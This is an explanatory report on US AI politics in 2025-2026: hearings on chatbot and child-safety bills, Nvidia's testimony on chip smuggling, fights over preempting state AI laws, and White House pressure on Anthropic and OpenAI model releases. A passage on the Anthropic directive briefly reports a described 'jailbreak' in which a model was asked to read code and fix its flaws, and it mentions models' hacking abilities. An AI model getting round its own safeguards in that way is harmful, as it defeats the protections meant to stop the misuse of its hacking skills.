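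The two chambers also disagreed about what to pass. The House approved its KIDS Act in June without the "duty of care" toward minors that many senators wanted to impose on platforms. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved four children's safety proposals that included family accounts for chatbots and this duty for social media. Several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Birnbaum reported that the chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn. But according to Solender, Speaker Johnson signaled in mid-September that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted past Election Day.

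The GUARD Act had not become law by early December 2026, and the Senate appears never to have voted on it. Senators included a different bill by Hawley and Durbin, which would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, in a package of changes to the annual defense bill. Durbin, who retires in January, urged Congress to pass the defense bill partly for that reason. With so little time left in the session, the GUARD Act would probably also need to be attached to a larger bill, or be reintroduced in 2027.

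Cruz's public doubts and his competing bill gave Majority Leader John Thune an ordinary reason to wait on the GUARD Act, so the delay does not prove Durbin's accusation.

### Jensen Huang and the smuggled chips

The Nvidia hearings of December 2026 were about export controls, the federal rules on which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. Congress wanted to know how Nvidia's best AI chips had reached China despite those rules, and whether the company had been honest about it.

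Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Tim Teter, its general counsel, agreed in November to give transcribed interviews to three House committees (Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026)). A transcribed interview takes place in private and has no five-minute limit on each member's questions. Huang's interview on December 1 lasted more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public for about three hours before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

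Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that US officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. Huang told the House in a written statement, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". A top House Republican nevertheless said Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling.

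Huang repeated the admission in public on December 3, telling senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

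These dates make Huang's earlier statements look worse. In May 2025 he told reporters there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, though by his own account he had known about the investigation since the previous year. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. An investigation is not proof, so he may have believed what he said, but a careful executive would have mentioned the doubt or at least avoided such a flat denial.

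Senators of both parties criticized Huang harshly. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said she could not tell whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew". Huang replied that Nvidia follows export rules but can't control how chips move through the supply chain. That defense is reasonable for a chip that has been resold several times, but weaker when Nvidia sold directly to a customer that resisted inspection.

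*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told Nvidia. The letters could settle what senators' questions did not. If they contain a clear warning to the company about Megaspeed, the answer "I don't recall" would be much harder to believe.

A bill on tracking chips has also raised questions about Nvidia's candor. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course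 we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

Foster has nothing in writing to support his account, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it. The association also represents companies that may find tracking harder than Nvidia would. Still, if Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade group publicly raise a doubt that Nvidia's own engineers did not share. Senators could ask Nvidia to answer the question under oath.

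The hearings also revealed contacts between Nvidia and the White House. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang disclosed that President Trump had called him twice in November, while Huang was briefly out of his post, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said Huang had received White House guidance on his testimony and had revealed that the administration asked Nvidia to donate to the White House ballroom. The interview transcript should show exactly what Huang said.

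If Meeks's account is accurate, officials also sought money from a company whose exports they control, which differs from the usual picture of industry influence, where companies seek favors from officials. Such a request can pressure a company even if no one mentions export licenses.

The Senate Banking Committee is now seeking testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls. After Lutnick backed out of one appearance, Scott raised the possibility of a subpoena (ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026)). On December 3 the committee authorized a subpoena for use if Lutnick does not appear on December 17 (CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026)). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, also wants to subpoena Nvidia's board.

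### Whether testimony changed minds

Scott is the best evidence of a changed position. On the day of Huang's Senate testimony, he signaled support for the first time for a group of bills to tighten chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Committee members want to add the bills to the annual defense bill. But Politico reported his support before noon, so Scott had probably decided before he heard most of Huang's answers. Many other Republicans had signaled support for tighter controls in November, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. The smuggling revelations seem to have influenced them more than the hearing did.

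Sponsors often write their bills before witnesses testify at the related hearings. Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on the day of his September 2025 hearing on AI policy, and the bill stalled. Hawley announced his bill on AI hacking the day before his September 2026 hearing on the subject. That November, he and Durbin introduced a bill against forced arbitration in cases of online harm to children, the day before a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. The testimony could not have shaped those first drafts, but it may have helped the sponsors win publicity and votes.

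The witnesses at the September 2026 hearing included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test AI models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo recommended that the law require evaluators to work inside AI companies during model development. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues kept to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, showed more interest in regulation, asking witnesses about options for reporting AI incidents.

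Hawley's belief in regulation "hardened" after he met parents, according to Axios, but it predated those meetings. At Altman's 2023 hearing, he suggested letting people sue AI companies that harmed them, and he voted against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, two months before the parents testified. The meetings may explain why he gave chatbots priority over other AI issues, which can matter a lot when a senator has time to push only a few bills.

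Cruz, who sits on the Judiciary Committee, usually favors light regulation, but his staff credited hearings with helping to shape the CHATBOT Act, which would put binding duties on AI companies. He had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act before the parents' hearing, so he already accepted some federal rules to protect children online. The hearings may have persuaded him to extend that approach to chatbots, but they do not seem to have changed his wider view of AI regulation.

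Officials who already agreed with the parents had little to learn from another hearing. Britt had already co-sponsored the GUARD Act when she asked in 2025 how many parents would have to tell the Senate about losing a child "before we act".

Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from January 2027 and say AI's rapid growth requires action (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)). Lieu has privately proposed that House leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI. Such a committee could investigate companies full time, but select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so its members would still depend on the committees that wrote or delayed the earlier bills.

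## The attempts to block state AI laws

Supporters of preemption tried four times in 2025 and 2026 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and an offer to trade preemption for child-safety legislation. None produced a federal law that overrides state AI laws in general. In each attempt, officials voted, signed letters or bargained over terms, and these actions reveal more about their positions than their speeches do.

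### The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill

The moratorium that House Republicans put into their tax and spending bill in May 2025 would have barred states and cities from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but said in June that she had not known it contained the moratorium. Andrews reports that by July she was among the House members who refused to support a final bill that included the moratorium.

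The budget bill appealed to the moratorium's supporters because reconciliation needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd rule, senators can remove provisions that have little to do with taxes or spending, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal funding. His version added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. A state that took a share of that money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

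Officials disagreed about how much a state would lose by refusing the condition. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million, or about $10 million for an average state. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell said it still held the program's original $42 billion "hostage", which would be more than $800 million for an average state. On Cantwell's reading, states had little choice, because a governor might give up $10 million to keep an AI law but hardly any could give up $800 million.

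State officials of both parties objected. Cantwell counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. The governors asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson in a letter to remove the provision. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's home state of Texas, called the measure "federal overreach". Texas had a new AI law due to take effect in 2026. Though these officials did not agree on how strict AI rules should be, they all thought states should be able to write them while Congress had none.

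### The 99 to 1 vote

Four Republican senators, including Marsha Blackburn, openly opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. Striking it required a majority, and their votes plus those of all 47 members of the Democratic caucus would total 51. If Cruz had won over one of the four, the vote would have been tied, and the moratorium would have survived unless Vice President JD Vance broke the tie against it.

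Cruz negotiated with Blackburn over the last weekend of June. Their compromise cut the moratorium to five years and made exceptions for some laws on children's safety and deepfakes (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). It kept the condition on broadband money. The exception for laws on a person's image and likeness mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

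The exceptions were weaker than they looked because even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company accused of breaking a child-safety law could argue that the law's burden was undue. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that the resulting lawsuits could create a new patchwork. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," referring to the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

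Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. She said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law before it blocked state AI laws. She and Cantwell then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

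The vote doesn't show how many senators oppose preemption, although officials and campaigners often cite it as proof that nearly all do. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium. Without Blackburn, he probably no longer had the votes to keep it, and a Republican who voted to keep it would have been on record against 17 Republican governors for no practical gain. Of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it, only four had been vocal opponents, though some of the other 48 may have quietly disliked it.

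The amendment also dealt only with a specific ban that put nothing in place of state laws. A senator could reject that ban and still want a federal standard that overrode some state laws. Cantwell said after the vote that senators could now work on a national framework. Cruz told the Senate that President Trump had considered the compromise "a terrific agreement", and he blamed "outside interests" for its collapse. The vote is good evidence that a moratorium without federal rules was unpopular by July 2025, but weak evidence about support for preemption in exchange for federal rules, which the Senate has never voted on.

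### The defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea on November 17, 2025, when he told Punchbowl News that Republicans were "looking at" putting preemption into the annual defense bill (Lima-Strong, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, 2025). Trump backed the idea on Truth Social the next day (Alvarez, 2025). The day after that, the news site Transformer published a leaked draft of an executive order that the White House could use if Congress did not act. The order would restrict broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation*, 2025).

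Cruz and Scalise circulated wording only privately. Adams (2025), writing in the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the provision could make many state laws protecting children moot. Republican leaders were also considering combining the provision with federal rules on children's online safety, according to a Politico report cited in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). This would have addressed one of Blackburn's objections.

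The leaders had some potential Democratic partners. Moderate Democrats and members of California's delegation had told Punchbowl that they also worried about a patchwork of state laws, according to an article reprinted by the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025). But the leaders had little time to agree on a text that would satisfy these Democrats.

State legislators objected again, in a letter quoted in an article that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. They argued that a blanket ban would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses" and nullify measures on consumer transparency, patient protection and government purchasing. They added that, after years of waiting, Congress had still passed no comprehensive federal law on privacy or social media.

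On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were "still looking at other places". Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) called this a defeat for a powerful coalition of technology companies backed by David Sacks. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, House Republicans had become more open to preemption, but the Senate was an obstacle because members of both parties opposed limiting state laws without a federal backstop.

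Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concludes that little or no AI regulation is politically impossible. The two defeats support a narrower claim, that Congress would not block state laws without offering a meaningful federal standard in return. Congress had not passed such a standard, so there was still little AI regulation at the federal level. Nobody voted on the defense provision, so the second attempt is weaker evidence than the first of where individual members stood.

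### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, nine days after Scalise's concession. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress blocks them. The order therefore directed federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, grants and new interpretations of federal law.

The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected it to argue mainly that existing federal regulations already override a state's law, or that the law violates the "dormant commerce clause", the doctrine that states may not discriminate against trade with other states or burden it excessively. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production even though most of the affected farms were in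 other states, so a state AI law is not invalid merely because it changes what companies do elsewhere.

The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and issue a notice making states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money. Other agencies had to look for grants on which they could impose similar conditions. A state could keep those grants by agreeing not to enforce the listed laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law. Once Commerce published its list, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.

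The Next Web (2026) describes exemptions for child safety, states' authority over where data centers are built, and state government purchasing. The order applies these exemptions to the legislation it asks advisers to recommend to Congress, not to the task force, which may sue over any state AI law it considers unlawful. Levy reports that the White House separately said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

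Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group (WLF, 2026). The table shows what each instruction had produced.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; has backed a company in two cases |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished as of June 22 |
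| Notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | "No final decision" as of June 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | March 11, 2026 | Draft released for comment on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list in June |
| Recommended legislation | None | White House framework released on March 20 |

WLF was still waiting for Commerce's list in June, so The Next Web's report that Commerce published it on time is probably wrong.

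The Federal Trade Commission's draft statement rests on the order's argument that laws against algorithmic discrimination force AI systems to change "truthful outputs", which might deceive users. Suppose a lender's model recommends rejecting more applicants from one ethnic group, and a state law requires the lender to correct this. Under the order's argument, the corrected recommendation could be deceptive. This depends on the original output being true, but a prediction about whether someone will repay a loan can be wrong or reflect past discrimination in the data.

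The agency's draft policy statement says a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, so a state could keep enforcing its law until a judge agreed with the agency, though the agency could argue that it is only interpreting what Congress has already enacted. Sequeira points out that Colorado had already repealed the law the draft used as its example.

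### The broadband money

BEAD, the federal broadband grant program, had approved nearly all states' construction plans by mid-2026. That left about $20 billion, which states want to spend on other things, such as upgrading emergency call systems. Whether an AI law could cost a state its share was still unsettled long after the March deadline.

Arielle Roth runs the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the program. At a House hearing on June 30 she spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but would not say whether states with AI laws would lose money, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, replied that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Matsui co-sponsored a bill to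 repeal the order.

Matsui's point is the main legal objection. Congress may attach conditions to grants, but it must state them clearly, and agencies cannot invent new ones. In Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*, the telecommunications analyst Blair Levin called the plan "almost certainly illegal". Levin compared it to a hypothetical Biden administration decision to withhold broadband money from states that restrict abortion, which Republicans would have called unlawful. The administration's position is harder to defend because the Senate refused in July 2025 to write a similar condition into law.

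The delay also annoyed Republicans who had not joined the argument about AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* lists Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska among the senators who asked for guidance after the order. Rural states like theirs have much to gain from the money. Two more Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, signed another letter with members of the Democratic caucus in September (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). According to StateScoop, the agency had by then explained how states could use some leftover money to connect more homes, but not what else they could buy.

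There is little sign that the unresolved threat deterred states widely, though a governor unsure which laws count as "onerous" may veto a bill to be safe. Levy reports that state legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, said of Trump's warning, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

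### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to block the state's AI act before it took effect in June. The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection rather than on the burden on interstate trade. It argued that the law violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected groups defined by race or sex. The law also exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In the Justice Department (2026) announcement, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". A ruling for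 the department on these grounds would threaten other states' laws on algorithmic bias but not laws like California's SB 53, which requires safety plans, so it would do little to create a single national standard.

No judge decided whether the Colorado law was constitutional, though WLF says the task force "won its first legal challenge". On the day the department stepped in, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. The law firm Jenner & Block describes this as a promise not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block the act. The court halted enforcement three days later. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people when they use AI. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

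The federal intervention probably made repeal more urgent, but Colorado was already moving toward it. Polis had asked for changes since signing the original law in 2024, and legislators had delayed its start. Even if the Justice Department had stayed out, the state would still have faced xAI's lawsuit and the June deadline.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the federal government's views, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the White House's promise to leave alone state laws that protect consumers and children. The administration could say it objects to how Minnesota wrote the ban, not to its purpose, and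 Trump did sign the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that law punishes people who publish such images, whereas Minnesota was trying to stop people from making them.

Lawsuits are a slow way to achieve uniformity. WLF, which favors federal preemption, points out that each case can challenge only one law, and that the department will find it harder to bring cases without a private company as plaintiff. In November 2026 the department set up another task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This task force enforces federal law and has no role in removing state laws.

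### The White House framework and the child-safety trade

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered in December. In this framework, it asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". According to Levy, it also asked for laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

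The framework proposed lasting preemption, whereas the failed moratorium would have expired after ten years. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes it as a request that Congress stop states from regulating AI development at all. But the framework offered some federal law in return, which senators had found missing in 2025.

In June the White House made that exchange more specific by offering the package that Stan reported, which combined child-safety rules with the NO FAKES Act. The package came close to meeting the conditions Blackburn had set a year earlier, lacking only the online privacy law.

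However, winning over Blackburn was no longer enough, because an ordinary bill also needed Democratic votes. Supporters of child-safety bills had a reason to refuse, since those bills already had wide support, as the Senate Commerce Committee's unanimous vote in August showed. A senator who expected the bills to pass anyway would gain nothing by giving up state laws, although the bills' later delays suggest that this expectation was too optimistic.

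The three-year preemption in the Obernolte–Trahan draft also met resistance. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt states, according to WLF.

A bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026)). Their letter shows that state officials who defend their own authority may also want federal regulation. This greatly weakens the claim that states simply want to keep the federal government out, though it leaves open how far a federal law should limit what states add to it.

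Congress had not passed any form of the trade by early December 2026. Rijo expects the Democrats' midterm victory to keep Republicans from passing preemption for at least two years. Democrats will not be able to impose their own version either, since Trump keeps his veto and most bills will still need 60 Senate votes.

### Uniformity, federalism and company influence

The main argument for preemption throughout was that companies cannot build one product to satisfy fifty legislatures. TechNet, a technology trade group, added that a pause would help Congress develop a national framework. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). That estimate deserves skepticism because state AI laws mostly regulate private companies, so most of the savings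 would have to reach the Treasury indirectly, such as through tax revenue from faster growth. The estimate therefore depends on how much growth the pause would cause.

States also copy one another. Illinois legislators based their 2026 bill on laws California and New York passed the year before, and added an audit requirement. A developer that already publishes safety plans in California can reuse much of that work. This overlap weakens the case against state laws on frontier models, which apply to a few large companies. The point applies less to rules on hiring or lending software, where states have chosen quite different approaches.

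Congress has the power to override state laws on interstate commerce, and it has done so for products from airline tickets to medical devices. Opponents of preemption often say that it violates states' rights, but the stronger federalist argument is about who should override state laws and what Congress should offer in exchange. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote that the US president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Blackburn and the state legislators made the practical argument that states were protecting people when Congress was not.

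Supporters of preemption can reply that leaving AI to the states does not give every state an equal voice. California has adopted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), and many of the largest developers are based there. A company may follow California's rules everywhere because running two systems costs more, so Texans can end up living under rules they had no part in making. This is a good argument for a national law but not for a moratorium, which would leave Texans with no rules and stop their state from writing any.

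Each side accused the other of serving outside interests. Blackburn and Cantwell said the moratorium would benefit large technology companies, while Cruz blamed unnamed groups for defeating it. Groups lobbied on both sides. TechNet supported the compromise, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants AI safeguards, lobbied Congress against the provision. The industry was also divided by 2026. Anthropic argued that courts should interpret any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states.

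The companies' power has limits. A coalition backed by the White House twice failed to block state laws while Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress. But the same companies also faced no new general federal law, so those that wanted neither state nor federal rules got half of what they asked for.

The court cases raise a more specific question about influence, because the Justice Department twice backed xAI, a Trump ally's company. One innocent explanation is that the department needs a company that a law directly affects, and xAI had already sued. Records of any contact between xAI and the department before April 24 would help show whether officials chose the Colorado case for its legal merits or at xAI's request.

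### Which officials changed position

Blackburn changed her position the most, going from opposition to compromise and back within a few days. Her stated condition changed little: she wanted federal protections for children and creators before Congress limited the states. In line with this, her March 2026 draft combined such protections with partial preemption. Her campaign for governor of Tennessee, announced in August 2025, may also explain her stance, since a candidate for governor has an obvious reason to defend state power. But she had opposed the moratorium since the Senate debate began, and concern for Tennessee's musicians was reason enough to oppose it.

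Greene turned against the moratorium after voting for the bill, saying she had not known the bill contained it. She said the moratorium violated states' rights and that nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her explanation reflects badly on how the House passed the bill, but it is believable, since the moratorium took up about two pages of more than a thousand.

Cruz changed his vote and supported striking the moratorium, but he still wanted to preempt state AI laws. Five months later, he was circulating new preemption language with Scalise, and he stood beside Trump in the Oval Office when the president displayed the signed order.

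Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-written the draft with a three-year preemption, made the clearest shift in policy position. In November 2026, after the election, she called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Companies would know the minimum required everywhere but would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. Courts or a federal agency would also have to decide which laws are "more protective", which could be difficult when, for example, one state requires an outside audit and another requires faster reports of accidents.

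## How the White House came to control model releases

In June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back another. This went much further than Biden's revoked order, which had never let officials block a release. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy". Congress had passed no new law on the subject, and the administration still opposed AI regulation.

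### The June order on early access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead in AI. Advanced models had become good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them.

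The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because that limit covers only the period before release to the partners.

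Unlike Biden, who had invoked the Defense Production Act, Trump cited only the president's general authority. Section 3(c) rules out using the framework to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out, however, that a mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

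Trump had refused to sign an earlier version of the order. According to a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, the only major change was that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases. This is better evidence of industry influence than most, because the companies objected to a longer review and the final order shortened the one in the earlier draft. But Trump may have wanted a shorter review anyway, and the final order still includes a review. The same critic considered the order a defeat for David Sacks's wing of the administration.

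### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.

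Commerce calls this kind of order an "is-informed letter" and has often used them to tell chip companies privately that they need a license to supply a particular customer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

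The directive used export law much more broadly than before, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. The directive also used a rule about particular countries' spies to restrict every foreigner, including Canadians. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power, though legislators sometimes write bills to settle doubts about existing law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

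The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained it. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick's stated concern was misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described, only verbally, a possible "jailbreak", or way around the model's safeguards, which was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same and that government testers had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before launch. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and the government released too little for outsiders to check whether it was. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for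 concern.

Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but that this directive was neither transparent nor fair.

Others suspected retaliation. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce never explained why it had singled out Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the feud to Anthropic's attempt to limit military uses of its Claude models. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. Officials approached OpenAI about a new model within two weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they had only wanted to punish Anthropic.

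Another company may also have influenced Commerce's action. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company told senior officials about the jailbreak before Commerce acted. A company can report a real danger and still benefit from a competitor's trouble. Officials could help outsiders judge the warning by naming the company and publishing a safe summary of what it found.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The models returned on July 1.

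### The request to OpenAI

Also on June 26, OpenAI said it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for, but not ordered, the limit because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, ran more tests, and OpenAI released the models to the public about two weeks later.

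A White House official then denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying "no such permission is required or granted" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This was formally correct, since the June order disclaims licensing and OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But refusing was hard because Commerce had just shut off a competitor's models in an evening.

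Critics on the right and left both concluded that the framework is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The free-market James Madison Institute argues that officials didn't need coercion, because CAISI already tested models with companies' consent. It also fears that a government with this power could hold models "hostage for political concessions".

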